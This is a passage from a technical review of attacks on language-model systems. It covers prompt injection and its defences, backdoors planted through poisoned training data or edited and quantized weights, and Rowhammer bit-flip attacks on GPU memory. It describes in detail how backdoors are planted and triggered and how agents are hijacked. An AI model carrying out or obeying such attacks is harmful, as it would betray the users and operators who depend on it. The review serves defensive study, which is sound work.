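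Miessler and Thacker are partly arguing about different things. The security industry keeps one catalogue for types of weakness (CWE), in which SQL injection is number 89, and another for specific flaws in specific products (CVE). Miessler's argument supports an entry for prompt injection in the first. Thacker's complaint concerns the second, where a company can't work out what to fix from the label "prompt injection" alone, and Miessler concedes that a bug report should show a particular attack and its impact. On this reading, the Copilot flaw was an ordinary software vulnerability, and the openness of language models to instructions in their data is a weakness that affects products built on them to varying degrees. TecnetOne, a security company, recounts a dispute over other Copilot reports in which the researcher objected that Anthropic's Claude rejected the same inputs. If one vendor's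 product resists an attack, another vendor can't blame the technology alone for being vulnerable to it.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of a query before adding the visitor's text as a value, so the database never interprets that text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar cure. A language model only predicts the next token, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. The NCSC had itself suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the SQL injection of the future, according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025).

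The post proposes a different comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program that someone with lower privileges manipulates into acting for them. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so developers should assume that attackers will sometimes succeed and limit the damage. As a rule of thumb, a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. For example, a company's assistant reading a stranger's email should be able to do only what the company would let the stranger do.

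*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) agrees with the NCSC and adds that SQL injection mostly stays within the database, while prompt injection can reach whatever the application can reach. Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) quotes practitioners who support the NCSC's advice, though one sees a difficulty with its recommendation to monitor these systems, because a hijacked assistant uses the user's own permissions and its actions look normal. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) think resisting these attacks will take fundamental advances in AI science.

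Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, defend the older comparison with SQL injection. They argue that SQL injection ended when programmers stopped trying to recognise malicious queries and separated commands from data by design. Since nobody can enforce that separation inside the model, they want to enforce it outside, with an ordinary program that checks each action. The NCSC recommends something close to this, so the two mostly disagree about which analogy will mislead developers less. Willison (2025) had already argued that parameterised queries protect completely when programmers use them correctly, and that online services that depend on databases would not be safe with a defence that worked 99% of the time.

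### What the defences achieved

Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent performed a harmful action and hid it from the user. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which gave them an advantage over most real attackers.

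Real attackers have an advantage too, because they can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite a separate test of Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would produce at least one success about 99% of the time, so some targets were probably much harder than others. All 13 models tested in the competition date from 2025. The organisers have repeated the competition with later models, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

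Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times. An attack can also do damage without taking control of the agent. In the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. Only 8.4% succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack.

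Filters try to catch the planted text before the model reads it. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested one with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. A fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time without the filter and never with it, but the filter also cut the agent's success on ordinary tasks, with no attack present, from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that adapted to the defence still succeeded 8.2% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues also describe an earlier test, by other researchers, of 12 published defences, mostly filters and training methods. Most of the 12 had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks, but adaptive attackers beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

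Limiting what an agent may do has worked better so far. Progent, a system that checks every tool call against fixed rules, cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% in its developers' test. When Narisetty and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small open model, the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. Their adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%, but they caution that they tried one attack template on one weak model. Another system, CaMeL, let no injection through within the limits of its test and completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

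All these percentages depend on how the researchers score the attacks. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a scorer that reported a success rate of 21.7% when the true figure was 1.2%, because it counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even harmlessly. Another error removed 91% of the attacks before the agent saw them but still counted them as trials, which would make a weak defence look strong. Benchmarks also have gaps in coverage. Chang and colleagues sorted the attacks in nine benchmarks by nine properties, such as whether the instruction waits for a condition or alters the agent's memory, and found that 13% of the possible pairings of categories had no test.

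Rules about an agent's actions also don't protect it from false content. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave an agent exposed to bad data. For instance, if a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that lists the wrong account number, the agent can send money to the wrong account while following only the user's instruction.

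## Poisoned training data and altered weights

A hidden instruction stops working once the page containing it is no longer in the model's input. Poisoning lasts longer because it changes the model's weights. An attacker can plant text where developers will collect pretraining data, the large body of mostly web text from which a model first learns language. They can also tamper with the much smaller datasets that developers use for fine-tuning, which for the news assistant include its users' ratings. A third method is to change the finished weights directly and pass on the altered model. Kiribuchi and colleagues call this model poisoning and treat it as a separate attack from data poisoning.

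Attackers also differ in their goals, and Vassilev and colleagues list three kinds of poisoning: availability, targeted and backdoor. Availability poisoning makes a model worse in general, for instance by swapping the labels on many training examples. The developer will probably notice, because the model's scores on ordinary tests fall. Targeted poisoning changes the answers on a few chosen inputs, such as questions about one bank. Backdoor poisoning adds a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a signal the attacker chose. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally and passes its tests.

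### How a backdoor forms

In a 2017 experiment that Smith and Ingram reproduce, a model trained on poisoned pictures of road signs misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the sign had a yellow square on it.

The yellow square is the only feature that always appears with the wrong label in the poisoned pictures, so the model lowers its loss by learning to link the two. Clean pictures have no yellow square, so the link barely changes the model's answers to them.

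Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, work this out exactly for a tiny model, a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker takes a share π of one class, shifts each point by a trigger of strength α and gives it the wrong label. If the neuron can only draw a straight boundary between the classes, a successful attack needs

α ∝ π^(−1/2)

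so an attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can also learn a feature of its own, training turns that feature into a detector for the trigger, and the requirement becomes

α ∝ π^(−1/4)

With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger now has to be only about three times as strong. In both cases the effect on clean accuracy shrinks with the square of π, so a test on clean data shows little. The proof covers one neuron and idealised data, but attackers had the same advantage against small image classifiers when these could learn their own features.

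### A share or a count

Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so if that share stayed fixed, attackers would need more poisoned data to compromise larger models. Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether it does in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

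The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). The main runs used 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, and some of the smaller models got half or double that. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Anthropic explains that the team chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it in a pretrained model without further training.

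The team measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. At a rise of 50, the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough at any size.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with the number an attacker would need if poisoning required a fixed 0.1% of the training data.

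| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| 250 documents as a share of the text | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed for a 0.1% share | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

In these experiments, diluting the poison with clean text gave almost no protection, and a larger dataset gives an attacker more places to plant poisoned text. The finding on dilution goes further than Seddik and Seddik's theory, in which a smaller share of poisoned text still requires a somewhat stronger trigger.

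The researchers found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. In the language experiment, models needed more poisoned samples when many of them were in the same training step. The researchers suspect that a model has to train on poisoned samples in a certain number of separate steps, which would explain why the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data.

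The 250-document result may not extend to every model or every kind of attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that making a model produce gibberish is much simpler than making it steal data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than leading commercial ones. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

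### Getting poison into the data

The experiments started with poisoned data already in the dataset, and in 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had argued that outsiders could put it there. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pages separately. An attacker who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. Carlini's team also estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which Souly and colleagues equate to about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset.

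Wikipedia's share of the documents is smaller in Dolma 3, a later version of the dataset, at 0.067%, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). But if a few hundred poisoned documents are enough, even a source this small can supply them.

Graf and colleagues studied a route that reaches many more sites, the comment sections under ordinary web pages. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and replaced existing comments in their own copies with poisoned ones. Then they ran the pages through the steps that developers use to extract and filter text. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data was

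0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The three factors are the share of pages with comments, the share of injected comments that survive text extraction, and the share that pass the filters. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to poison 250. Roughly 6,300 of those pages would have comments, and automated tools can post that many.

The estimate probably overstates what an attacker could achieve. The comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment were many times longer, so 250 comments may not have the same effect. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' test, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. Their filters came from one openly published pipeline, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. Advertisements failed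 as a route because the text that crawlers save omits their content.

### More harmful behaviour, and survival through later training

Graf and colleagues then trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters picked the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, the gap fell to 2.6 points, but it was still 7.4 points in the smallest model.

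Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an agent that works through a computer's command line download and run an attacker's program whenever it met a trigger. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then put them through three stages of clean training. The attacker controlled only the pretraining text.

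The backdoor survived, and in the largest model it succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a certain company's name in a folder path. It succeeded on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters planted in the agent's input. The everyday trigger is worse for the victim, who supplies it by working normally. Poisoned and clean models scored almost the same on general tests, 58.5% and 58.3%.

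The researchers counted a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 tries. A score of 92.7% could reflect an average success rate of only 8% per try, and a score of 10.5% could reflect a rate of about 0.35%. This measure is reasonable for an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly, but it doesn't show how often a single try succeeds.

When the poison consisted of sample conversations in which an assistant ran the command, the attack succeeded only 3.2% of the time with the everyday trigger. The successful version used ordinary technical prose, such as notes on a software change, that stated the rule as a fact. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way more easily than a belief about what a situation requires.

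At 0.1%, the attacker also contributed about half a million documents, far more than 250. In a single training run with the rare trigger and 2,500 documents, the largest model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. The team did not try fewer documents with the everyday trigger. It also did not vary the amount of clean text, so the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this behaviour.

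*SilentCall* (2026) varies both the number and the share of poisoned examples, although only in fine-tuning. In 161 runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no run produced a hidden tool-use backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when nearly half the data was poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000. This supports the view that the number matters, but the number needed was several times higher than for a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish. Too little clean data also spoiled the attack, because the model then misbehaved without the trigger and was easy to catch.

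Later training sometimes disables a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning data created a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time, but a clean round of preference training, in which a model learns to favour better answers over worse ones, disabled it. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of training barely changed the success rate, which went from 92.0% to 91.3%. One possible reason for the difference is that the disabled backdoor produced harmful answers, which preference training is meant to discourage, while safety examples about conversation have little to do with a terminal command.

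The evidence on model size conflicts too. In Graf and colleagues' tests, the bias faded more in larger models, while Hu and colleagues' backdoor grew stronger with size. This may be because a vague preference behaves differently from a fixed command. Neither team trained a model close to the size of a leading commercial one.

### Editing the finished weights

An attacker who has a copy of a model can alter its weights without poisoning its training data, either by retraining the model on examples of the desired behaviour or by changing selected weights directly. In a direct edit, the attacker looks for parts of the network that ordinary inputs hardly use, makes them respond to a trigger and connects them to the wanted output. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) applies this method to agents by reprogramming such dormant neurons. An attacker can also cause hardware faults that change weights in a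 running machine's memory.

The news company would probably get altered weights by downloading a model. The model would load safely and answer well. Safetensors would not help, because a file that contains only numbers can still contain altered weights.

### Backdoors that appear after compression

The company's conversion of the weights to a more compact format, called quantization, rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values:

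ŵ = s × round(w / s)

where s is the spacing between the allowed values. If s is 0.1, then 0.27 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many different full-precision models therefore turn into the same compressed model, and a test of one of them certifies nothing about the compressed version.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can exploit the rounding of a model's weights. The attacker first trains a model to misbehave and works out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. In the paper's example, a weight that rounds to 0.3 can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.35. The attacker then retrains the model on clean data, keeping every weight within its range. The resulting model behaves well at full precision, but rounding brings back the malicious behavior. Because the rounding itself is the trigger, the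 user's input need not contain anything unusual.

Dardini and colleagues tested translation from English into Ukrainian with invented military messages. The altered models never confused friend and foe at full precision, but swapped them in up to 85% of cases after compression. The effect varied with the compression method and the model, so the attack is less reliable when the attacker can't predict which method a user will choose. The messages were machine-written and repetitive, which may have made the swap easier to learn.

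In practice, users mostly rely on more complicated methods that choose the spacing to suit each block of weights, which makes exact ranges impossible to calculate. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that estimated ranges are good enough to attack nine widely used GGUF formats. Across three models, compression raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points, the rate of inserted attacker-chosen content by 85.0 and the rate of refusing harmless requests by 30.1. Volunteers often do the conversion and upload the result, so an honest person can end up distributing the malicious version.

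Other forms of compression can also trigger the attack. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) demonstrates it on five models with pruning, which deletes weights that seem unimportant. Most of these attacks require the attacker to control the full weights or the compression tool. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) moves the attack into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that people add to a model they already trust.

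The news company can protect itself with fairly little effort by testing the compressed file that it will actually run. The tests would probably catch a model that refuses harmless questions, but they could miss a slight bias about one bank. *ReQOR* (2026) proposes a repair that compares the compressed model with the original on harmless inputs and corrects the differences inside the compressed model. The repair needs the full-precision file, which someone who downloads a ready-made compressed version may not have.

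### Looking for a backdoor

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, spent several years on this problem in its TrojAI programme. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe two main ways to examine a finished model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running it. It is fast and works best on small models when the examiner has others to compare, but the traces become too faint in large models. Trigger inversion searches backwards for an input that sets off suspicious behaviour. It did better as models grew but needed much more computation.

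Both work poorly on language models, because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, and nobody can search all possible texts. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection is obsolete for today's largest models. They also found "natural" Trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns without any attacker, such as linking cows with grassy backgrounds. Attackers can exploit these too. Because natural Trojans exist, finding a trigger does not prove that anyone planted it.

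A search may find something close to the trigger without proving that a backdoor exists. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applies its method to a public model with a known backdoor and finds phrases that resemble the trigger, but none of them set off the behaviour. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), however, reports that words other than the planted trigger also activated the backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that similar-looking triggers usually had no effect, so how close a searcher has to get seems to depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor.

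Looking inside the model is promising when the investigator already knows the trigger. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a simple classifier used the model's internal numbers to recognise triggered inputs with over 96% accuracy. However, it was trained on examples with and without the trigger, which a defender who suspects nothing would not have. *LLM Forensics* (2026) adds that the internal features that recognise a trigger are not always the ones that produce the behaviour, so removing the features that recognise it may leave the backdoor working. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem because a cleaned model may keep some of the weakness.

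Poisoned training data is hard to filter out when it reads like ordinary technical writing, so Hu and colleagues prefer to check what an agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent still has to issue the command, and a separate program or a person can block it. As with prompt injection, this does little for the news assistant, which only produces text.

### How much access the attacker needs

Smith and Ingram object that academic attacks often ignore operational conditions and may fail in practice. The objection is strong for the agent backdoor, because Hu and colleagues gave the attacker half a million documents in the corpus. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker using only comments would need about 13 million successful posts to place that many. The objection is weaker for the attack that uses 250 documents, though nobody has shown that whole attack either,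 from a live web page to a finished assistant. Anthropic argues that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting their pages into the dataset, since anyone who could guarantee one page could make it longer.

Poisoning fine-tuning data requires access to a company or its suppliers. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors who write such data, but say that researchers know less about how feasible this is. The breach at Mercor makes it plausible that an outsider could reach a supplier's systems.

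Attackers need the least access to spread altered weights, because anyone can upload a model and wait for people to download it. An intruder on a company's servers has easier options, such as tampering with the chat template, but might still prefer to alter the weights because the change would survive reinstalling the software if the company kept the same model file.

Anthropic thinks poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to commit first and the developer can inspect the dataset and the model afterwards. The news company downloaded only the weights, so it can't inspect the dataset.

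## Faults, tampering and leaks in the hardware

Even if the news company tests its compressed weights, finds nothing wrong and secures the file, an attacker can still change the assistant's answers. The server copies the weights into the GPU's memory to answer questions, and the attacker can alter that copy without changing the file.

A hardware attack can take three forms. An attacker can induce a fault, making sound hardware err by pushing it outside the conditions it was designed for. They can also tamper with a chip before the buyer receives it by adding a hidden circuit, called a hardware Trojan. Finally, they can exploit a side channel, which is a leak of information through how long a chip takes, how much power it draws or what it sends to other parts. These all depend on what the chip is computing, so measuring them can reveal secrets without changing anything.

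### How Rowhammer works

A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip regularly refreshes every row. In GDDR6, the memory on many Nvidia graphics cards, a full round of refreshes takes at most 32 milliseconds. The chip has to open a whole row to read any data in it, and this slightly disturbs the rows beside it. If a program opens one row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell in a neighboring row loses so much charge that its bit flips.

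Operating systems keep programs apart by refusing requests for another program's memory. Rowhammer gets round this because the attacker reads only their own rows of memory, and the damage happens in neighbouring rows, which can belong to another program. The problem has grown as manufacturers have packed memory cells more tightly. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the first bit flips took about 139,000 row openings in DDR3, an older type of computer memory, but only 10,000 in its successor, DDR4.

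Manufacturers responded with target row refresh, in which the chip tracks frequently opened rows and refreshes their neighbours early. The tracker can follow only a few rows at a time, so attackers open many decoy rows to keep it from tracking the ones used in the attack.

Attackers can't choose which memory cells are weak, because that depends on small manufacturing variations. They therefore hammer their own memory first and note where bits flip, then release that memory at the right moment so that the system puts the victim's data there.

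### What one wrong bit does

A common 16-bit format stores a number as one sign bit s, five exponent bits e and ten fraction bits m:

value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

A weight of 0.5 has exponent bits 01110, which is 14, and a fraction of zero, so its value is 2^(−1). Flipping the highest exponent bit changes the exponent to 11110, which is 30, and the weight to 2^15, or 32,768. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) uses this example and compares it with other flips in the same weight. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the lowest fraction bit gives about 0.5005.

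A model multiplies each weight by a number from the previous layer and adds up the results. One term with a weight of 32,768 can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones, and every later layer then uses the wrong sum. Many language models use another 16-bit format, BF16, which has eight exponent bits. In BF16, the same flip of the top exponent bit multiplies a weight by 2^128, which turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38.

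The news company's 8-bit weights are whole numbers from −128 to 127 times a fixed spacing. Flipping the top bit shifts a weight by 128 steps, so a stored 10 becomes −118. The fixed range limits the damage from a flip but doesn't rule it out.

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. Lin and colleagues hammered four banks (sections of memory) on one Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card also available in the cloud, and found eight bit flips. In each of five image classifiers, using one such flip to change the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit weight cut accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points. Error correction was off, and the attacker's program shared the card with the victim's.

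A weight of 32,768 is easy to spot and sometimes makes the program fail with a numerical error. Guo and colleagues therefore looked for bit flips that keep a weight within the normal range of its layer. They tested seven language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In BF16, one flip brought each model's score on a multiple-choice test to zero. When they could alter only the 8-bit weights, one flip did the same in 11 of 14 cases.

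Even if the changed weight looks normal, the damage to the model is easy to notice. Random guessing would score 25% on that test, so a score of zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, and the news company's users would complain within minutes. The attacker also has to flip exactly the right bit. In the largest model, the search found 40 bits, out of roughly 237 billion, that could each ruin the test score. It tried only the most promising candidates, so there may be more, but a random flip would almost certainly miss them.

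### Backdoors from flipped bits

Flipping a bit can also plant a backdoor, as Xiang Li and colleagues showed in 2025 with their OneFlip attack. The last layer of an image classifier scores each answer by adding up features that earlier layers detected, each multiplied by a weight. OneFlip picks one of these weights and flips a bit that makes it much larger. The attacker then designs a trigger, a small pattern that activates the matching feature far more strongly than ordinary pictures do. The attack worked 99.6% of the time on average, without any poisoned training data.

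That figure depends on flipping the chosen bit and few others, which is difficult in real memory. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran OneFlip on three modules of DDR4, the kind of memory that serves a computer's main processor. Hammering also flipped bits the attacker had not targeted. The table shows the results for VGG-16, an image classifier that labels 93.3% of ordinary pictures correctly when intact.

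| Memory module | Memory pages with weak cells | Pictures with the trigger that got the attacker's answer | Ordinary pictures read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 7.1% | 77.3% | 75.2% |
| Micron | 36.7% | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| Samsung | 60.9% | 70.1% | 66.7% |

An owner would soon notice that a classifier had become this much worse. On a smaller model, OneFlip worked well with the SK Hynix module, which has the fewest weak cells, and poorly with the Samsung one.

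The ROBBIN attack works around the problem of unplanned bit flips. It first maps every bit that will flip on a particular memory module, then places the model's weights so that all the flips together produce the backdoor. It succeeded about 90% of the time on all three modules and kept accuracy on ordinary pictures above 83%. Unplanned flips are therefore an obstacle only when the attacker can't study the victim's memory in advance.

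ROBBIN's 90% was not all due to the bit flips, though. Its trigger is a patch covering about a tenth of the picture, and on one model the patch alone fooled the undamaged classifier 49% of the time with 32-bit weights and 62% with 8-bit weights. On the same memory module, the flips raised these rates to 90% and 95%. Roughly half or more of the effect was therefore ordinary evasion, which needs no access to the hardware.

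Such a backdoor exists only in the running copy of the model and disappears when the server reloads the model file, so an investigator who loads the file to examine it will find a clean model.

### From one flip to the whole machine

In 2026 researchers began attacking page tables instead of model weights. The GPU uses a page table to look up where a program's data is in physical memory. Programs can't edit page tables, which keeps them out of each other's data. But the GPU stores the tables in its own memory, where Rowhammer can corrupt them.

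The attacker arranges for one of their own page tables to sit on a weak memory cell. Flipping the bit in that cell changes an entry in the table, and with careful preparation the changed entry makes one of the attacker's addresses point to another of their page tables. The attacker can then edit this second table like ordinary data and give themselves access to all of the GPU's memory without flipping any more bits.

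In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues used this method to read and write all of the host computer's main memory. They also tested 25 high-end cards and found that nearly all the A6000s were vulnerable. By hammering from both sides of the victim row and in many banks at once, they produced an average of 129 flips per bank, compared with two in the first GPUHammer experiment. Error correction was off, and so was the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that the researchers recommended switching on the IOMMU, and that the RTX 3060, a consumer card, is also vulnerable.

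Switching on the IOMMU doesn't stop every such attack. The GPU's driver, the host software that controls the card, runs with high privileges and trusts some data that the GPU is allowed to write. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) corrupted that data and gained full control of the host with the IOMMU on and error correction off.

GPUBreach also used Rowhammer against AI systems in new ways. It copied a language model's weights out of GPU memory. It also altered a single instruction in the Nvidia library that does the matrix arithmetic, which cut image classifiers' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. In the formula y = f(x; w), this changed the computation f and left the weights w intact, so a company that checked every weight in memory would not detect it.

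### Error-correcting memory and GPUThor

After GPUHammer, Nvidia advised customers to turn on error-correcting memory (ECC). For every 16 bytes of data, the card stores one extra byte calculated from them, and it repeats the calculation when it reads the data. If one bit has flipped, the mismatch shows which one, and the card repairs it. If two bits have flipped, the card detects the error but can't locate it, and it stops. Three flips can produce the same mismatch as a single flip elsewhere, in which case the card changes a fourth bit and continues with wrong data.

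This works as long as flips are rare. If n flips fall at random among G groups of 16 bytes, the expected number of groups with two flips is about

n² / 2G

GPUHammer produced 22 bit flips in four memory banks of an A6000 GPU. Those banks hold about 33.6 million error-correction groups, so the expected number of pairs of flips in the same group is 0.000007, and error correction would repair all 22 flips. But the number of such pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, so an attack that produces far more flips can defeat error correction.

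Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) built that attack in *GPUThor*. Earlier attacks had spent most of their effort on decoy rows. Opening the important rows more often was an obvious improvement, but GPUs merge repeated requests for the same row into one. The team found requests that the hardware does not merge and worked out when the memory checks for busy rows. This let them open the important rows 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did, and they produced 57,247 flips in the same four banks. The formula predicts 49 pairs, and they found 53.

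With error correction off, GPUThor produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The time needed to take over a machine with an A6000 fell from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes. Across the four cards, GPUThor produced 387 double flips and two triple flips within single groups, including 306 double flips and both triples on the A5000.

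The team could test the attack with error correction on only on their own A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not let customers enable it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* is therefore wrong to report that the attack took over the host on all four cards with error correction enabled. On the A6000, hammering caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one that it got wrong without reporting it.

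Each detected error crashed every program on the card, which stayed unusable until someone reset it. This happened about once an hour, and at typical repair times it would keep a cloud machine offline for around five and a half hours a day. An attacker could also use these errors to take over the host, because the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects one. If the IOMMU is off, the attack needs less than a millisecond to gain full control. With the silent error, it succeeded even with the IOMMU on. Finding the right cells without causing a crash took about four days, with no one else using the card.

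In a new notice on August 21, 2026, Nvidia advised customers to use error correction and the IOMMU together, watch error counts and restrict untrusted programs, according to The Next Web. A sudden rise in repaired errors is a useful warning, but Lin and colleagues found that the A6000's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand. A lasting fix would need stronger error correction or memory that counts how often each row opens, and a software update can't add either.

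### Faults that users may not notice

A crash or a ruined test score gives the attacker away. Researchers have also looked for flips with subtler effects.

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, in which a small component called a router sends each word to a few of many sub-networks. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* that a handful of these sub-networks largely determine when a reply ends. Switching off fewer than four of them on average made replies about 60 times longer, and most ran to the limit of 1,024 tokens. Bit flips in the router can have the same effect. The replies stay mostly sensible, but a company that pays by the token gets a much larger bill. The experiments ran on A100 server cards, on which nobody has demonstrated Rowhammer, so they are evidence of what such flips would do, but not that an attacker could cause them there.

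*From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, November 2026) examines bit flips in data other than the model's weights. The news assistant starts every request with the same standing instructions. To save work, serving software commonly processes these instructions once, keeps the resulting numbers in GPU memory and lets every request read that copy. A bit flip in the copy affects all later users until the software discards it. vLLM, a popular serving program, does not check the copy for errors.

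The two researchers simulated such flips in software on Qwen3-8B, an open model, choosing bits that would not reduce its replies to nonsense. The table covers flips of the highest fraction bit and includes only questions that the model answered correctly before the flips.

| Task | Answers that changed | Changed answers that were wrong | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 13% | 2.3% | 0.29% |
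| Trivia questions | 0.53% | 59% | 0.31% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 64% | 6.0% | 3.8% |

The losses are small, and an attacker can't choose which answers go wrong. Even without a flip, processing the multiple-choice questions in different batches made 1.5% of the answers wrong. Most of the losses were on questions the model sometimes gets wrong anyway, so the errors look like its ordinary mistakes.

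A more worrying result involved the test's standing instructions, which told the model to refuse medical questions. In 11 of 30 flips, it refused and then gave a medical opinion anyway, though only on two of the 89 requests. A rule against investment advice in the news assistant's instructions might weaken in the same way. Yamamoto and Matsuura recommend checking the stored copy, since watching the answers is unlikely to reveal the problem.

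### Which conditions hold in practice

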